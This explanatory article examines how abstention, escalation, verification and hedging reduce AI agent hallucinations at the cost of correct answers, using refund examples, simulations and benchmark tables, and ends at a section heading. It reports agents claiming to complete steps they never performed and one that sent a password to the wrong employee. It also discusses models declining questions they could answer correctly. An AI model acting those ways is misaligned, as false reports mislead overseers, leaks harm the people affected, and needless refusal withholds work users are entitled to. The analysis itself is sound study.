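# What abstention and verification cost AI agents: fewer hallucinations, fewer correct answers

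## What can an agent do when it is unsure, and what does each choice cost?

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that works towards a goal by choosing and carrying out actions in other systems. It may search a database, run a command, edit a file or pay out money. Language models sometimes produce false statements, and an agent can act on them. Developers reduce these errors by having the agent stay silent when it is unsure, by checking its steps, or by sending doubtful cases to a person. Each measure also stops some correct answers and actions, so the agent delivers less correct work by itself.

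### Agents and their hallucinations

*A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) distinguishes an agent from a chatbot by whether the system works out its own sequence of actions and whether those actions change the state of other systems. By this definition, a program that looks up a shop order, decides whether the refund policy covers it and sends the money is an agent, while a chatbot that only explains the policy is not. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed agents, applies a similar test, which in practice requires write access to a computer and the ability to choose tools (outside programs that the model can call).

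*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as working in a loop. The agent forms a plan from its goal and its current understanding of the situation, turns the plan into an action, observes the result, stores it in memory and updates its understanding. Because the agent observes only part of its surroundings, its understanding can be wrong, and an error in one round carries into the next.

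In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Other researchers define hallucination differently, which makes rates from different papers hard to compare. Many count every factual error. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, want to reserve the word for confident errors, so a wrong date with an honest "I'm not certain" attached would no longer count. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) measures how often a model answers when it should have abstained. By that measure, two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, scored zero on 100 questions that came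 without any supporting evidence. With the same set-up, the models also abstained on 10% of the questions they could have answered. Most uses of the word cover false outputs presented as if they were known.

In agents, hallucination moves from sentences to actions, as *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) describes. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a collection of test cases for agents, classes a wrong action as hallucinated if it rests on fabricated or misperceived information. Clicking a button that does not exist is therefore a hallucinated action, while navigating to the wrong page is merely a wrong one. In one test case, an agent had to message several employees about invalid passwords. After finishing with Mike Chen, it tried to open the chat with Mark Johnson, but the click failed and Mike's chat stayed open. The agent carried on as if the switch had worked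 and sent Mark's password to Mike.

*Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) sorts tool-calling mistakes into two kinds. An agent may call a tool that does not exist or is irrelevant to the task, or it may call a suitable tool with undefined parameters or unsupported values. Lin and colleagues add cases where an agent claims to have completed a step it never performed.

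How much damage such a mistake does depends partly on whether anyone notices. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) distinguishes clean failures from silent ones. In a clean failure, the agent gets an error message and can try again, as may happen when it passes a command option that the installed program does not support. In a silent failure, nothing in the system prompts a repair. For example, if the agent gives the instruction "replace lines 40–52" for a file that has since shifted by one line, the edit overwrites the wrong lines and reports success.

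### Silence, doubt, checks and people

Calling an agent unsure means only that its confidence signal is low. This signal is a number that should show how likely an output is to be right. The model may state it ("I am 90% sure"), or software may compute it, for instance from how often the model gives the same answer to a repeated question. If the number is below a chosen value, called the threshold, the system does something other than go ahead.

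The bluntest alternative is abstention, in which the system declines to answer or act and nobody else takes over the case. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field by Wen, Yao and colleagues, also counts expressions of uncertainty as abstention, whereas the narrow sense covers only outright refusal. Outright refusal prevents wrong answers without extra labour, but it also withholds right ones, which the person who asked has to find elsewhere or do without.

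An unsure agent can escalate the case to a human. If it escalates every case, it makes no errors of its own but saves no work. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) compares the loss from escalating with the loss from acting. Escalating always takes a person's time, even when the agent had the right answer. Acting causes no loss when the agent is right, but a larger loss than escalating when it is wrong. The relative size of these losses determines how confident the agent should be before it acts.

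Abstaining and escalating are easy to confuse because the same threshold can trigger both. Abstaining loses any correct answer the agent would have given, while escalating delays the answer and takes up a person's time. Which one happens depends less on the model than on the organisation around it. If a company sends doubtful cases to an inbox that no one reads, its system is in effect abstaining, even if the product description calls it escalation.

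Verification means using a program, another model or a person to check an answer or action, before or after it takes effect. When a check fails, the agent still has to decide whether to retry, stop or ask someone. Checking takes time and computation on every step it covers, including the steps that were fine. It also raises false alarms, which hold back correct answers or actions. In Althoubi's example, the text-search program grep accepts the option "--colour", a British-spelled alias, but a checker that builds its list of valid options from the help text may miss the alias and so reject a valid command.

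Althoubi defends such false alarms as a fair price, since the agent gets a message and can try again, while a silently corrupted file may go unnoticed for a long time. That seems right where a second attempt is possible. Where the agent has no other way to do the task, a false alarm costs as much as an abstention. (Althoubi also writes of the *verifier* abstaining, and there the effect is the reverse: the checker gives no verdict and the command runs.)

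Hedging means giving an answer together with a statement of doubt. Yona and colleagues recommend it as an alternative to answering outright or staying silent. Suppose a system has 60% confidence in each answer in a set, and 60% of them are right. If it must avoid errors, it has to withhold the whole set, including the correct answers. Hedging lets it present them all as hypotheses, but the reader must then decide which ones to trust or look up. Yona and colleagues also stress that hedges must vary from case to case, because attaching the same caution to every answer doesn't help the reader tell which ones are more likely to be right.

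They consider the objection that users prefer decisive answers and may read constant hedging as incompetence, and reply that a hedge can be limited to one date or one line of code. For agents, a more important limit is that actions can't be hedged the way statements can. An agent can tell a customer that a refund is probably due, but it must either pay the refund or not. The closest equivalent is a warning that lets the action proceed, which helps only if somebody reads the warning in time.

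### One hundred refund requests

In a hypothetical example, an agent handles 100 refund requests and would get 80 right and 20 wrong if it decided them all. The operator sets a confidence threshold, and the agent holds back the 30 requests it is least confident about. It would have gotten 15 of those right.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent decides | 65 | 5 | 70 |
| Agent holds back | 15 | 15 | 30 |
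| All requests | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Coverage is the share of cases the system handles by itself, here 70 of 100, or 70%. Selective error is the share of those cases it got wrong, 5 of 70, or about 7%. The error over all cases is 5 of 100, or 5%, which is always coverage multiplied by selective error (0.70 × 7.1% ≈ 5%). The threshold also discards 15 of the 80 correct decisions, about 19%, a kind of loss that Yona and colleagues call the "utility tax".

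Both error rates were 20% before the threshold and both have dropped, but they measure different things. A customer who has just received a decision wants to know how often such decisions are wrong, which is 7% of the time. A manager planning for mistakes per 100 incoming requests needs the 5% figure. A lower error over all requests does not prove that the agent can spot its own mistakes. If the operator picked the 30 requests at random, this would remove on average 24 right decisions and 6 wrong ones, leaving 56 right and 14 wrong. The error over all requests would fall from 20% to 14% without anyone having identified a mistake, while the selective error would stay at 20%.

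Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, call the two rates selective risk and generalized risk. Selective risk is the probability that an output is wrong *given* that the system accepted it, and generalized risk is the probability that it is wrong *and* accepted. They consider selective risk the right figure for telling a patient how much to trust a diagnosis the system has accepted. They prefer generalized risk for comparing methods across all thresholds, because averages of selective risk give too much weight to high-confidence errors.

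Neither rate shows the 15 lost decisions, and an agent can score well on either by doing almost nothing. Kalai and colleagues observe that a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors. Yona and colleagues therefore ask for two figures together: accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, and attempted accuracy, the share of attempted questions answered correctly. In the refund example, the threshold raises attempted accuracy from 80% to about 93% but lowers accuracy from 80% to 65%. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, the agent would score 15 points lower with the threshold than without it. According to Kalai and colleagues, most benchmarks score this way, which rewards guessing.

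Now suppose the 30 requests go to a clerk who, on a generous assumption, decides every one correctly. The result is 95 right decisions and 5 wrong ones, and none of the agent's correct decisions are lost. At six minutes a case, the clerk spends three hours, half of them on 15 requests that the agent would have decided the same way. Those 15 customers waited for an answer the system already had. The 5 remaining errors never reached the clerk because the agent's confidence in them was high, so reviewing the 30 more carefully would not fix them. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same proportions to make the general point that being right on 80% of cases does not by itself make an agent ready or unready for use. That depends on whether people can find the wrong 20% and what the search costs.

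The example also shows the difference between calibration and discrimination in a confidence signal. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the average rate of being right. Discrimination is how well the signal ranks right outputs above wrong ones. Suppose the signal had only two values, 0.93 for the requests the agent decides and 0.50 for those it holds back. It would be almost perfectly calibrated, because the agent is right on 65 of the 70 requests it decides (93%) and would be right on 15 of the 30 it holds back (50%). The threshold would still block those 15 correct decisions.

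The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the chance that a random right output scores above a random wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance level and 1.0 is perfect. Here 65 of the 80 right decisions fall in the upper group and 15 of the 20 wrong ones fall in the lower group, so the right decision scores higher in 61% of pairs. Another 34% are ties, so the AUROC is about 0.78. The operator could remove all the errors without losing any right decisions only if the signal scored every right decision above every wrong one, and confidence signals don't separate them that well.

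### The reject option before language models

Engineers met this problem in machines that read printed characters. C. K. Chow published on it in 1957 and 1970, and *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (2025) cites both papers, along with later work that added a "reject option" to standard statistical methods. Under Chow's rule, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states it, a machine accepts a label only if the label's probability exceeds one minus the cost of rejecting, so a rejection cost of 0.2 requires a probability above 0.8. Chow assumed that the machine has the exact probabilities, but *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that these are usually unknown in real problems, and *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) considers the rule inappropriate for scores that are only estimates.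 Selective classification combines a classifier with a confidence score and a threshold, and Traub and colleagues credit work on it to Chow, El-Yaniv (2010), and Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017). Research on learning to defer added a human expert to whom the classifier can route a case; DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju name Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020). From about 2020, researchers applied these ideas to language models. Wen and colleagues list, among others, Kamath and colleagues (2020), who trained a separate component to predict whether a model's answer would be right. While a character reader made this choice once per character, an agent makes it at every step, since each tool call, in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's account, is also a decision not to ask a human first.

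## Why does cutting hallucinations also remove correct answers?

A confidence threshold removes correct answers because models often assign the same confidence to right and wrong answers. Yona and colleagues base their argument on this overlap. They argue that developers have reduced factual errors mostly by training models that encode more facts, and much less by improving how well models distinguish the facts they have encoded from those they haven't. They conjecture that this ability to distinguish is inherently hard to improve. If they are right, systems that have to avoid errors will keep withholding some correct answers.

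Their argument covers factual questions with one clear answer, put to models that cannot search the web.

### Calibration without discrimination

The extreme case in their paper is a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. A confidence threshold either keeps every answer or withholds them all.

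Suppose a signal scores every right answer 0.52 and every wrong answer 0.51. The scores are useless as probabilities, but a threshold between them would remove every error without removing any correct answers. A threshold's effectiveness depends on how well the signal ranks right answers above wrong ones. Calibration helps the operator predict what error rate a given threshold will produce, but it doesn't reduce the number of correct answers lost in reaching that rate.

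A calibrated signal can separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly only if every value is 0 or 1. If it assigns 0.8 to a group of answers, calibration implies that one in five of them is wrong, and the threshold must either keep or reject the whole group.

Recalibrating the confidence scores does not solve this problem. If answers with a stated confidence of 0.9 are right only 70% of the time, a common method called isotonic regression relabels them 0.7. It can merge neighbouring scores, but it never moves a lower-scored answer above a higher-scored one. Yona and colleagues cite several studies that found only a weak correlation between calibration and discrimination across confidence scores. So a developer who reports good calibration has not shown that abstention will remove few correct answers.

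### A simulated model that is wrong a quarter of the time

To estimate the loss, Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, of which 25% were wrong. They drew a confidence score for each correct answer from a Beta(1.8, 1) distribution, which puts more weight near 1, and for each wrong answer from a Beta(1, 1.3) distribution, which puts more weight near 0. They chose these distributions to match a calibration plot that Nakkiran and colleagues published in 2025. They then applied isotonic regression, which left almost no calibration error, so any remaining loss had to come from the overlap between the two distributions. The AUROC was 0.71.

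Both curves have simple formulas, so the loss at any threshold *t* on the raw score takes only a line to work out:

- share of correct answers lost = *t*^1.8
- share of wrong answers let through = (1 − *t*)^1.3

Suppose the operator wants the system to answer no more than 5% of all questions incorrectly. It starts at 25%, so only a fifth of the wrong answers may pass, which means (1 − *t*)^1.3 must equal 0.2. The threshold is then about 0.71, and the system loses 0.71^1.8, or 54%, of its correct answers. Yona and colleagues report 52% from their own sample.

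The figures in the table below are arithmetic from the two formulas and do not appear in the paper.

| Threshold | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers let through | Questions answered | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.30 | 11% | 63% | 82% | 16% | 19% |
| 0.50 | 29% | 41% | 64% | 10% | 16% |
| 0.71 | 54% | 20% | 40% | 5% | 13% |
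| 0.90 | 83% | 5% | 14% | 1% | 9% |
| 0.985 | 97% | 0.4% | 2% | 0.1% | 5% |

At a threshold of 0.71, the system meets the target of wrong answers on 5% of all questions, but 13% of the answers it gives are wrong (12% using the paper's figure of a 52% loss of correct answers). Reducing that share to 5% requires a threshold of about 0.985, at which the system loses 97% of its correct answers and responds to about one question in fifty. "Cutting errors from 25% to 5%" can therefore mean losing about half the correct answers or nearly all of them, depending on whether the 5% refers to all questions or only to those answered.

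The loss is this large because the two curves overlap everywhere, so no range of scores contains only errors. By the same arithmetic, an answer with a raw score of 0.71 is right about 82% of the time, so an operator who sets the threshold there discards some answers that are nearly as likely to be right. Answers with a raw score of 0.1 are still right 40% of the time, and even at 0.99, about 6% are wrong.

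The signal still helps, because an operator who withheld answers at random would have to drop 80% of the correct ones to reach the same target. Stopping the first errors also loses far fewer correct answers than stopping later ones. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.3 loses a little less than one correct answer for each wrong answer stopped, while raising it from 0.71 to 0.9 loses almost six.

A better signal loses fewer correct answers. For the same target of errors on 5% of all questions, Yona and colleagues give a loss of about 28% of correct answers at an AUROC of 0.85 and less than 5% at 0.95 or above. The selective error would still be about 8% in the first case and 6 to 7% in the second. These losses depend partly on the shape of the curves, because two signals with the same AUROC can differ in where their scores for right and wrong answers overlap. If those scores followed two bell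 curves of equal width, the losses at 0.71, 0.85 and 0.95 would be about 52%, 27% and 7%. The claim that the loss becomes negligible at 0.95 is therefore a bit sensitive to the set-up, but the steep fall between 0.71 and 0.95 is not. Yona and colleagues advise researchers to publish the whole curve of correct answers lost against errors remaining, since AUROC alone doesn't show how many correct answers are lost at a particular target.

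### How good are published confidence signals?

The simulation matters only if real signals are about as weak as the simulated one. Yona and colleagues collected AUROC values from other papers and found that most fell between 0.70 and 0.85 for realistic factual questions. Farquhar and colleagues (2024) reported an average of 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task. Their signal, semantic entropy, measures how much several sampled answers to a question differ in meaning. On medical questions, Savage and colleagues (2025) got at most 0.79 with GPT-4. The lowest values, 0.68 to 0.72, come from Kang and colleagues (2025), who had GPT-4o-mini write biographies. Yona and colleagues consider that task the closest to obscure facts. They know of no method that comes near 0.95 on questions that demand a lot of knowledge.

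They also describe their simulated 0.71 as consistent with the average in the literature. That seems overstated, because 0.71 lies near the bottom of their own range and two of the three studies they single out report 0.79. In the bell-curve version of the calculation, 0.79 means losing about 38% of correct answers to reach the 5% target. That is still a large loss, but noticeably smaller than the headline figure.

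The survey is also short, and the models it names are old. An AUROC also depends on the questions as well as the signal. Even a crude signal will rank right answers above wrong ones if half the questions are trivial and the other half hopelessly obscure, but the same signal will do badly if all the questions are near the limit of what the model knows. An operator therefore can't assume that a published value holds for the agent's own workload.

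### What models do on obscure facts

Researchers test the limits of a model's knowledge with "long-tail" questions, which ask for simple facts about things that few texts mention. OpenAI's SimpleQA, described in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. In an early result, Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, declined 75% of the questions and answered 79% of the rest incorrectly, so declining often does not by itself show that a model's remaining answers are reliable.

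Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cut the SimpleQA set from 4,326 questions to 1,000. They removed near-duplicates (119 questions asked when Colombian municipalities were founded) and corrected wrong reference answers. A typical remaining question asks which university awarded David Hibbett his bachelor's degree. They tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 without tools, and the table below shows six of them. The column of wrong answers is calculated by subtraction.

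| Model | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | No answer | Right, of questions attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% | 55.9% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 43.7% | 5.4% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 62.6% | 3.0% | 35.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% | 54.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 17.3% | 23.1% | 59.6% | 42.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.5% | 21.4% | 66.1% | 36.9% |

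Yona and colleagues plot these results with accuracy on the horizontal axis and attempted accuracy on the vertical axis. A model that answers everything lies on the diagonal because its two figures are equal, and most models are close to it. Models that abstain often lie far to the left. The top right corner, where a model would answer nearly everything correctly, is empty. Yona and colleagues interpret this as a lack of discrimination, the ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones.

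The plot supports them less than they suggest. Ignorance alone would explain the empty top right corner. If Gemini 2.5 Pro could recognise all its own errors, it would answer 55% of the questions with no mistakes, which would put it directly above its present position and far from the corner. It is more telling that no model got more than 55.9% of its attempted questions right, however many it declined. The points also belong to different models, so the plot can't show how many correct answers any one model gave up. Claude Opus 4 left 64.5% of the questions unanswered, and nobody knows how many of those it would have gotten right. Finding out would require testing the same model at several thresholds.

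Comparisons between models with similar accuracy look more encouraging. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), which tests models on entities from a knowledge graph (a database of facts and the links between them), two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each described 38.8% of the entities correctly. Llama abstained more and hallucinated on 30% of the entities, compared with 59% for Gemma. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) includes a similar pair, tested on just over 100 questions that team members wrote from their own specialities. Claude Sonnet 4 was right on 68.6% and wrong on 16.7%, while DeepSeek-V3.1, which never declined a question, was right on 67.9% and wrong on 32.1%. In both pairs, the model that abstained more was right at least as often. Abstaining may still have removed some of its correct answers, because it might have scored higher than the other model if it had answered every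 question.

Successive versions of one model provide stronger evidence. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark that originally had 6,000 questions from six fields, including law, health and software engineering. Its prompt, which *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reprints, instructs the model to make clear when it does not know, because that is better than a wrong answer. The main score, which *AA-Omniscience* (2025) defines, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so an abstention counts as zero and blind guessing does not raise the score on average.

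On that version, Artificial Analysis listed Google's Gemini 3 Pro with an accuracy of 56% and a net score of 16, and its successor Gemini 3.1 Pro with 55% and 33. Subtracting the net score from accuracy gives 40% wrong answers for the older model and 22% for the newer one, so errors fell by almost half while accuracy dropped by one point. If Gemini 3 Pro had cut its errors that much by applying a signal like the simulated one, it would have lost about nine points of accuracy. Either Google improved the model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, or the new version could answer more questions correctly but abstained on some of them. In both cases, the share of correct answers did not rise, which is some evidence against the view that progress comes mainly from greater knowledge.

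Newer models can also make fewer errors. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro made 35% fewer than Gemini 2.5 Pro on a test of facts recalled from memory. But higher accuracy doesn't necessarily bring better abstention. *AbstentionBench* (2025) measures abstention recall, which is how often a model abstains when it should. A Llama 70B model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 had the highest accuracy, 81%, but a recall of only 46%. The ordinary Llama 3.3 70B had 78% accuracy and 66% recall. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had 80% accuracy and 66% recall, so reasoning training doesn't always lower recall. On most of the test sets, when models did abstain, they were nearly always right to. Those sets include questions that nobody could answer, which are easier to spot than a fact the model only half remembers.

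### The newest results

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, drops questions that had become too easy, so its scores are not directly comparable with earlier ones. The company publishes results for the top three models on each measure, and for some models the remaining shares can be calculated from those results.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it answers about 22% of the questions wrongly and leaves about 10% unanswered or only partly answered. Leaving partial answers aside, its attempted accuracy is about 76%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. Artificial Analysis defines that rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did *not* get right, so it doesn't directly measure how many answers are wrong. Together, the two figures imply that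 Carbon answers about 59% of the questions correctly and just under 5% wrongly, and leaves more than a third unanswered or only partly answered. Its attempted accuracy is about 93%.

These figures seem too good for a signal as weak as the simulated one. If Carbon would get 75% right when forced to answer every question, which is seven points above the best accuracy on the benchmark, then abstaining removed 22% of its correct answers and 82% of its wrong ones. The simulated signal would remove about 57% of the correct answers to stop the same share of wrong ones. If Carbon would get fewer than 75% right, it lost less than 22% of its correct answers. The simulation would fit only if Carbon could get about 87% right when forced to answer, and no result on the benchmark suggests that any model can.

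This inference rests on rounded figures for a single model, and a wide mix of easy and hard questions may make the result look better than it is. Still, it is some evidence that discrimination has moved beyond the range that Yona and colleagues found in older papers. Correct answers are still lost, however. About 7% of Carbon's answers are still wrong, and reducing that further seems to remove many correct ones. Gemini 4 Argon, from the same family, has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but because it is not among the top three by net score, its accuracy can't exceed about 49%. Argon is right on at least nine percentage points fewer questions than Carbon and wrong on at most three points fewer. Comparing two different models is loose evidence, but the pattern resembles the bottom rows of the simulation, where removing each of the last errors loses the most correct answers.

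All of these tests measure memory. Haas and colleagues found that models with access to tools scored almost perfectly on their questions. An agent that can search will therefore lose far fewer of these answers, provided it searches when it needs to and the fact is available.

### What the impossibility theorems cover

Researchers have proved that hallucination is unavoidable in some sense, but most of their theorems concern systems that have to answer. Kalai and Vempala (2024), for example, showed that a calibrated model must hallucinate at a rate of at least the share of facts that appeared exactly once in its training data. When a system may abstain, the question is how much it can answer without error.

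Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, considers a program that receives sentences of arithmetic and may reply yes, no or abstain. It must say yes to every sentence that the axioms prove and no to every sentence they refute, and it may abstain on the rest. No such program exists. If it did, the sentences it answered yes to would form a set that a computer could always decide, containing every provable sentence and no refutable ones, and logicians have known since the 1950s that no such set exists. A program that never errs in this domain must therefore abstain on some sentences that do have an answer, or otherwise fail to settle them.

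The result is about the worst case in an infinite domain. Imamura points out that it does not apply to simpler theories, such as arithmetic with addition alone, and that it does not estimate how often real models hallucinate. It implies nothing about a benchmark of 1,000 facts, since a program could store the answers.

*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) describes a model that has learned that two countries were negotiating and that one of them wanted a trade agreement, but not how the talks ended. If the model abstains completely, it withholds correct information, and if it names a tariff cut of 15%, that figure is made up. It can also report the talks and state that it has no information about the outcome, which is accurate but may disappoint the person asking. Karpowicz's theorems give conditions under which the answer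 a model combines from its internal parts carries more confidence than those parts supplied. He stresses that such an answer can still be true, and that the theorems do not show that every model or every query must fail. However, he also describes a result by Suzuki and colleagues (2025) that hallucinations can become statistically negligible with enough good training data.

The theorems rule out perfection in certain settings, but they don't determine how many correct answers a real system has to give up. An operator who wants to know whether the loss is 5% or 50% has to measure it.

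### Could better probes find the errors?

Some researchers think that a language model represents internally whether a statement is true, and that current methods for telling correct answers from wrong ones read that representation poorly. They train probes, small classifiers that predict from a model's internal activations whether its answer is right. If a good enough probe existed, withholding answers that scored below a threshold would remove errors and keep nearly all the correct answers.

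Yona and colleagues accept that this work may ease the trade-off but doubt that it can remove it, because that would require one representation of truth that holds across the entire long tail of facts. They point out that probes generalise poorly beyond the kind of question they were trained on, and that models make some errors with high internal confidence. They also cite an experiment by Joglekar and colleagues (2025), who trained models to confess misbehaviour. The models learned to confess deliberate violations but not hallucinations. Yona and colleagues infer that a model can't report errors that it does not represent as errors.

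The evidence on probes is weaker than the conclusion drawn from it. When a probe fails on new material, the probe or its training data may be at fault, and the information may still be in the model. An operator also doesn't need a universal probe. If an agent handles only insurance claims, a probe that works on those claims is enough.

When a model has never come across a date and produces a plausible one, a probe only has to detect that the model is guessing, and it is reasonable to hope that guessing leaves some internal trace. When a model has learned a falsehood from many texts that repeat it, recalling the falsehood may look the same internally as recalling a truth. Better probes could therefore remove many wrong guesses while losing few correct answers, but might catch few learned falsehoods. How much of the loss is permanent would depend on the mix of these errors, which the benchmarks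 above do not separate.

Yona and colleagues prefer to have models express their doubt, which requires a model to detect only that it is uncertain, not whether it is right. For a system that must either answer or stay silent, the claim that it will always lose many correct answers is still a conjecture. This conjecture fits the signals in their survey well, but Gemini 4 Carbon's results suggest that it may already overstate the loss for the best current models.

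## Are the correct answers that disappear really the easy ones?

On average, the correct answers that a threshold removes come from harder questions than the ones that remain. People who complain about over-cautious systems usually have an easy case in mind, such as a chatbot that declines a question it answered correctly the day before. Such cases aren't typical, but they occur for at least four reasons, and their number depends a lot on the system.

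### What counts as easy

For an operator, it is more useful to judge how easy a question is by how often a particular model gets it right when it has to answer than by features of the question, such as how many web pages repeat a fact or how many steps a logic problem takes. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, define difficulty this way, as the model's probability of error. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, estimated it by having GPT-4o answer each multiple-choice question 20 times with the options in a different order.

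Repeated attempts matter because a single correct answer can be luck. If a model gets a question right in 5 of 20 attempts, a threshold that blocks one of those five removes a correct answer to a question that is hard for the model. Counting every lost correct answer as an easy case therefore overstates how many easy cases were lost.

### What a perfect signal would remove

Suppose 100 questions fall into ten groups of ten, and the model's chance of being right is 5% in the hardest group, 15% in the next, and so on up to 95%. If it answers everything, it gets 50 right on average. If its confidence always equals its true chance of being right and it answers only when that confidence is at least 0.5, it skips the five hardest groups. On average, this prevents 37.5 errors and loses 12.5 correct answers. All the lost answers come from questions the model gets wrong more often than right, so none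 of them are easy cases.

However, a quarter of the remaining answers are still wrong. To cut that share to 5%, the operator has to keep only the easiest group of questions. This loses 40.5 of the 50 correct answers, including those to questions that the model gets right 85% of the time. Even when a perfect signal ensures that easy questions are dropped last, a strict enough target still removes some of them.

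Real models seem to abstain mostly when their confidence is low. Kumaran and colleagues gave four models 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, rewritten with four answer options each. One asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 and offers Michael Sugeno (correct), Kazuo Tanaka, Linus Pauling and "Golden Gate". The researchers first measured each model's confidence with no way to abstain, then asked the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining. Confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second, and its effect was about ten times as large as those of the other factors they tested, including the question's topic and wording.

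They also changed confidence directly in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. Adding a pattern of internal activity typical of confident answers made the model abstain less, and adding the opposite pattern made it abstain more. This is good evidence that confidence drives abstention rather than just correlating with it.

A model's confidence may not track a question's difficulty. Kumaran and colleagues found that the confidence a model stated in words helped predict when it would abstain, even after accounting for the confidence computed from its output probabilities. Yet stated confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, so abstention depended partly on the less reliable signal. The prompt also warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

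### When the signal puts easy cases in the wrong place

The most direct way for a model to lose an easy question is to be underconfident about it. Pan and colleagues tested 16 models for this. They let each model answer or decline a set of factual questions, then asked it the declined questions again with instructions to always answer. From the two rounds they estimated a Refusal Index, the rank correlation between a model's probability of declining a question and its probability of getting it wrong. An index of 1 means the model is always more likely to decline a harder question than an easier one, and 0 means declining is unrelated to difficulty.

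Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, scored 0.49 on SimpleQA, and five open models averaged 0.48 on questions drawn from Wikipedia. These scores are well above zero, which supports the view that most refused questions are hard, but models with such scores can still make many mistakes about which questions to refuse.

The formula behind the index gives a rough estimate of how often a model declines easy questions. Consider a hypothetical model that declines 30% of all questions and could answer half of all questions correctly. With an index of 0.49, it would lose about 15% of its correct answers, compared with 30% if it declined at random. It would decline about 55% of the hardest quarter of questions and about 10% of the easiest quarter. This calculation assumes that the two probabilities are related as in a pair of correlated bell curves, which fitted the models' behaviour better on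 average than the three alternatives that Pan and colleagues tried.

Pan and colleagues tested five open models with four prompts, from mildly to very cautious. The more cautious prompts made the models decline more questions without making them much better at choosing which ones. From the mildest prompt to the most cautious, the share of correct answers fell by an amount equal to 80% of its average, while the index hardly changed on average.

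The index was lower when the models worked from documents that didn't settle the question, averaging 0.32 on a test where some documents had the answer removed and 0.24 on one where some contradicted each other. An agent that searches the web will find both kinds of documents, so its refusals may reflect difficulty less accurately than a benchmark of plain factual questions suggests.

### When easy and hard cases share one value

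Models state their confidence using very few distinct numbers, which gives operators few thresholds to choose from. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, tested nine models on up to three sets of yes-or-no tasks, for 25 combinations of model and task. The stated confidence took between 1 and 13 distinct values, with a median of 6. In the median combination, 58% of the cases shared the most common value. GPT-5-nano gave the same confidence every time, so an operator using a threshold could only accept all of its answers or none.

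Suppose that 580 of 1,000 cases share a stated confidence of 0.9 and that 90% of them are right. To stop the 58 errors in that group, the operator has to hold back 522 correct answers, including answers to questions that the model would never get wrong. In a task that involved judging whether one sentence follows from another, GPT-4o-mini gave two sentence pairs the same score of 0.85 but was right about only one, so no threshold on that score could have separated the correct answer from the error.

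*Rescaling confidence* (2026) found the same clustering on a finer scale. Six models could choose any whole number from 0 to 100, but each used only 15 to 28 of them, mostly round ones. Llama 4 Maverick's answers were the most varied, yet they were only about as spread out as if it had used four values equally often. Gemini 3.1 Pro's were about as spread out as if it had used two.

*Rescaling confidence* reports that the coarse confidence scores still separate right answers from wrong ones relatively well, and Sun and colleagues found that they order most cases sensibly. The loss comes from ties, so its size depends on where the operator needs to set the cutoff. Ties do little harm if the cutoff that meets the target error rate falls between two common scores.

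Software can break many of the ties by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to each digit of its stated confidence. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) reports that the numbers Qwen3-32B stated gave at most 12 distinct values, while the digit probabilities gave at least 630. Asking for more decimals does not work. When Sun and colleagues requested three, the scores became worse at ranking cases in all six combinations they tested.

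### When a check or a prompt ignores difficulty

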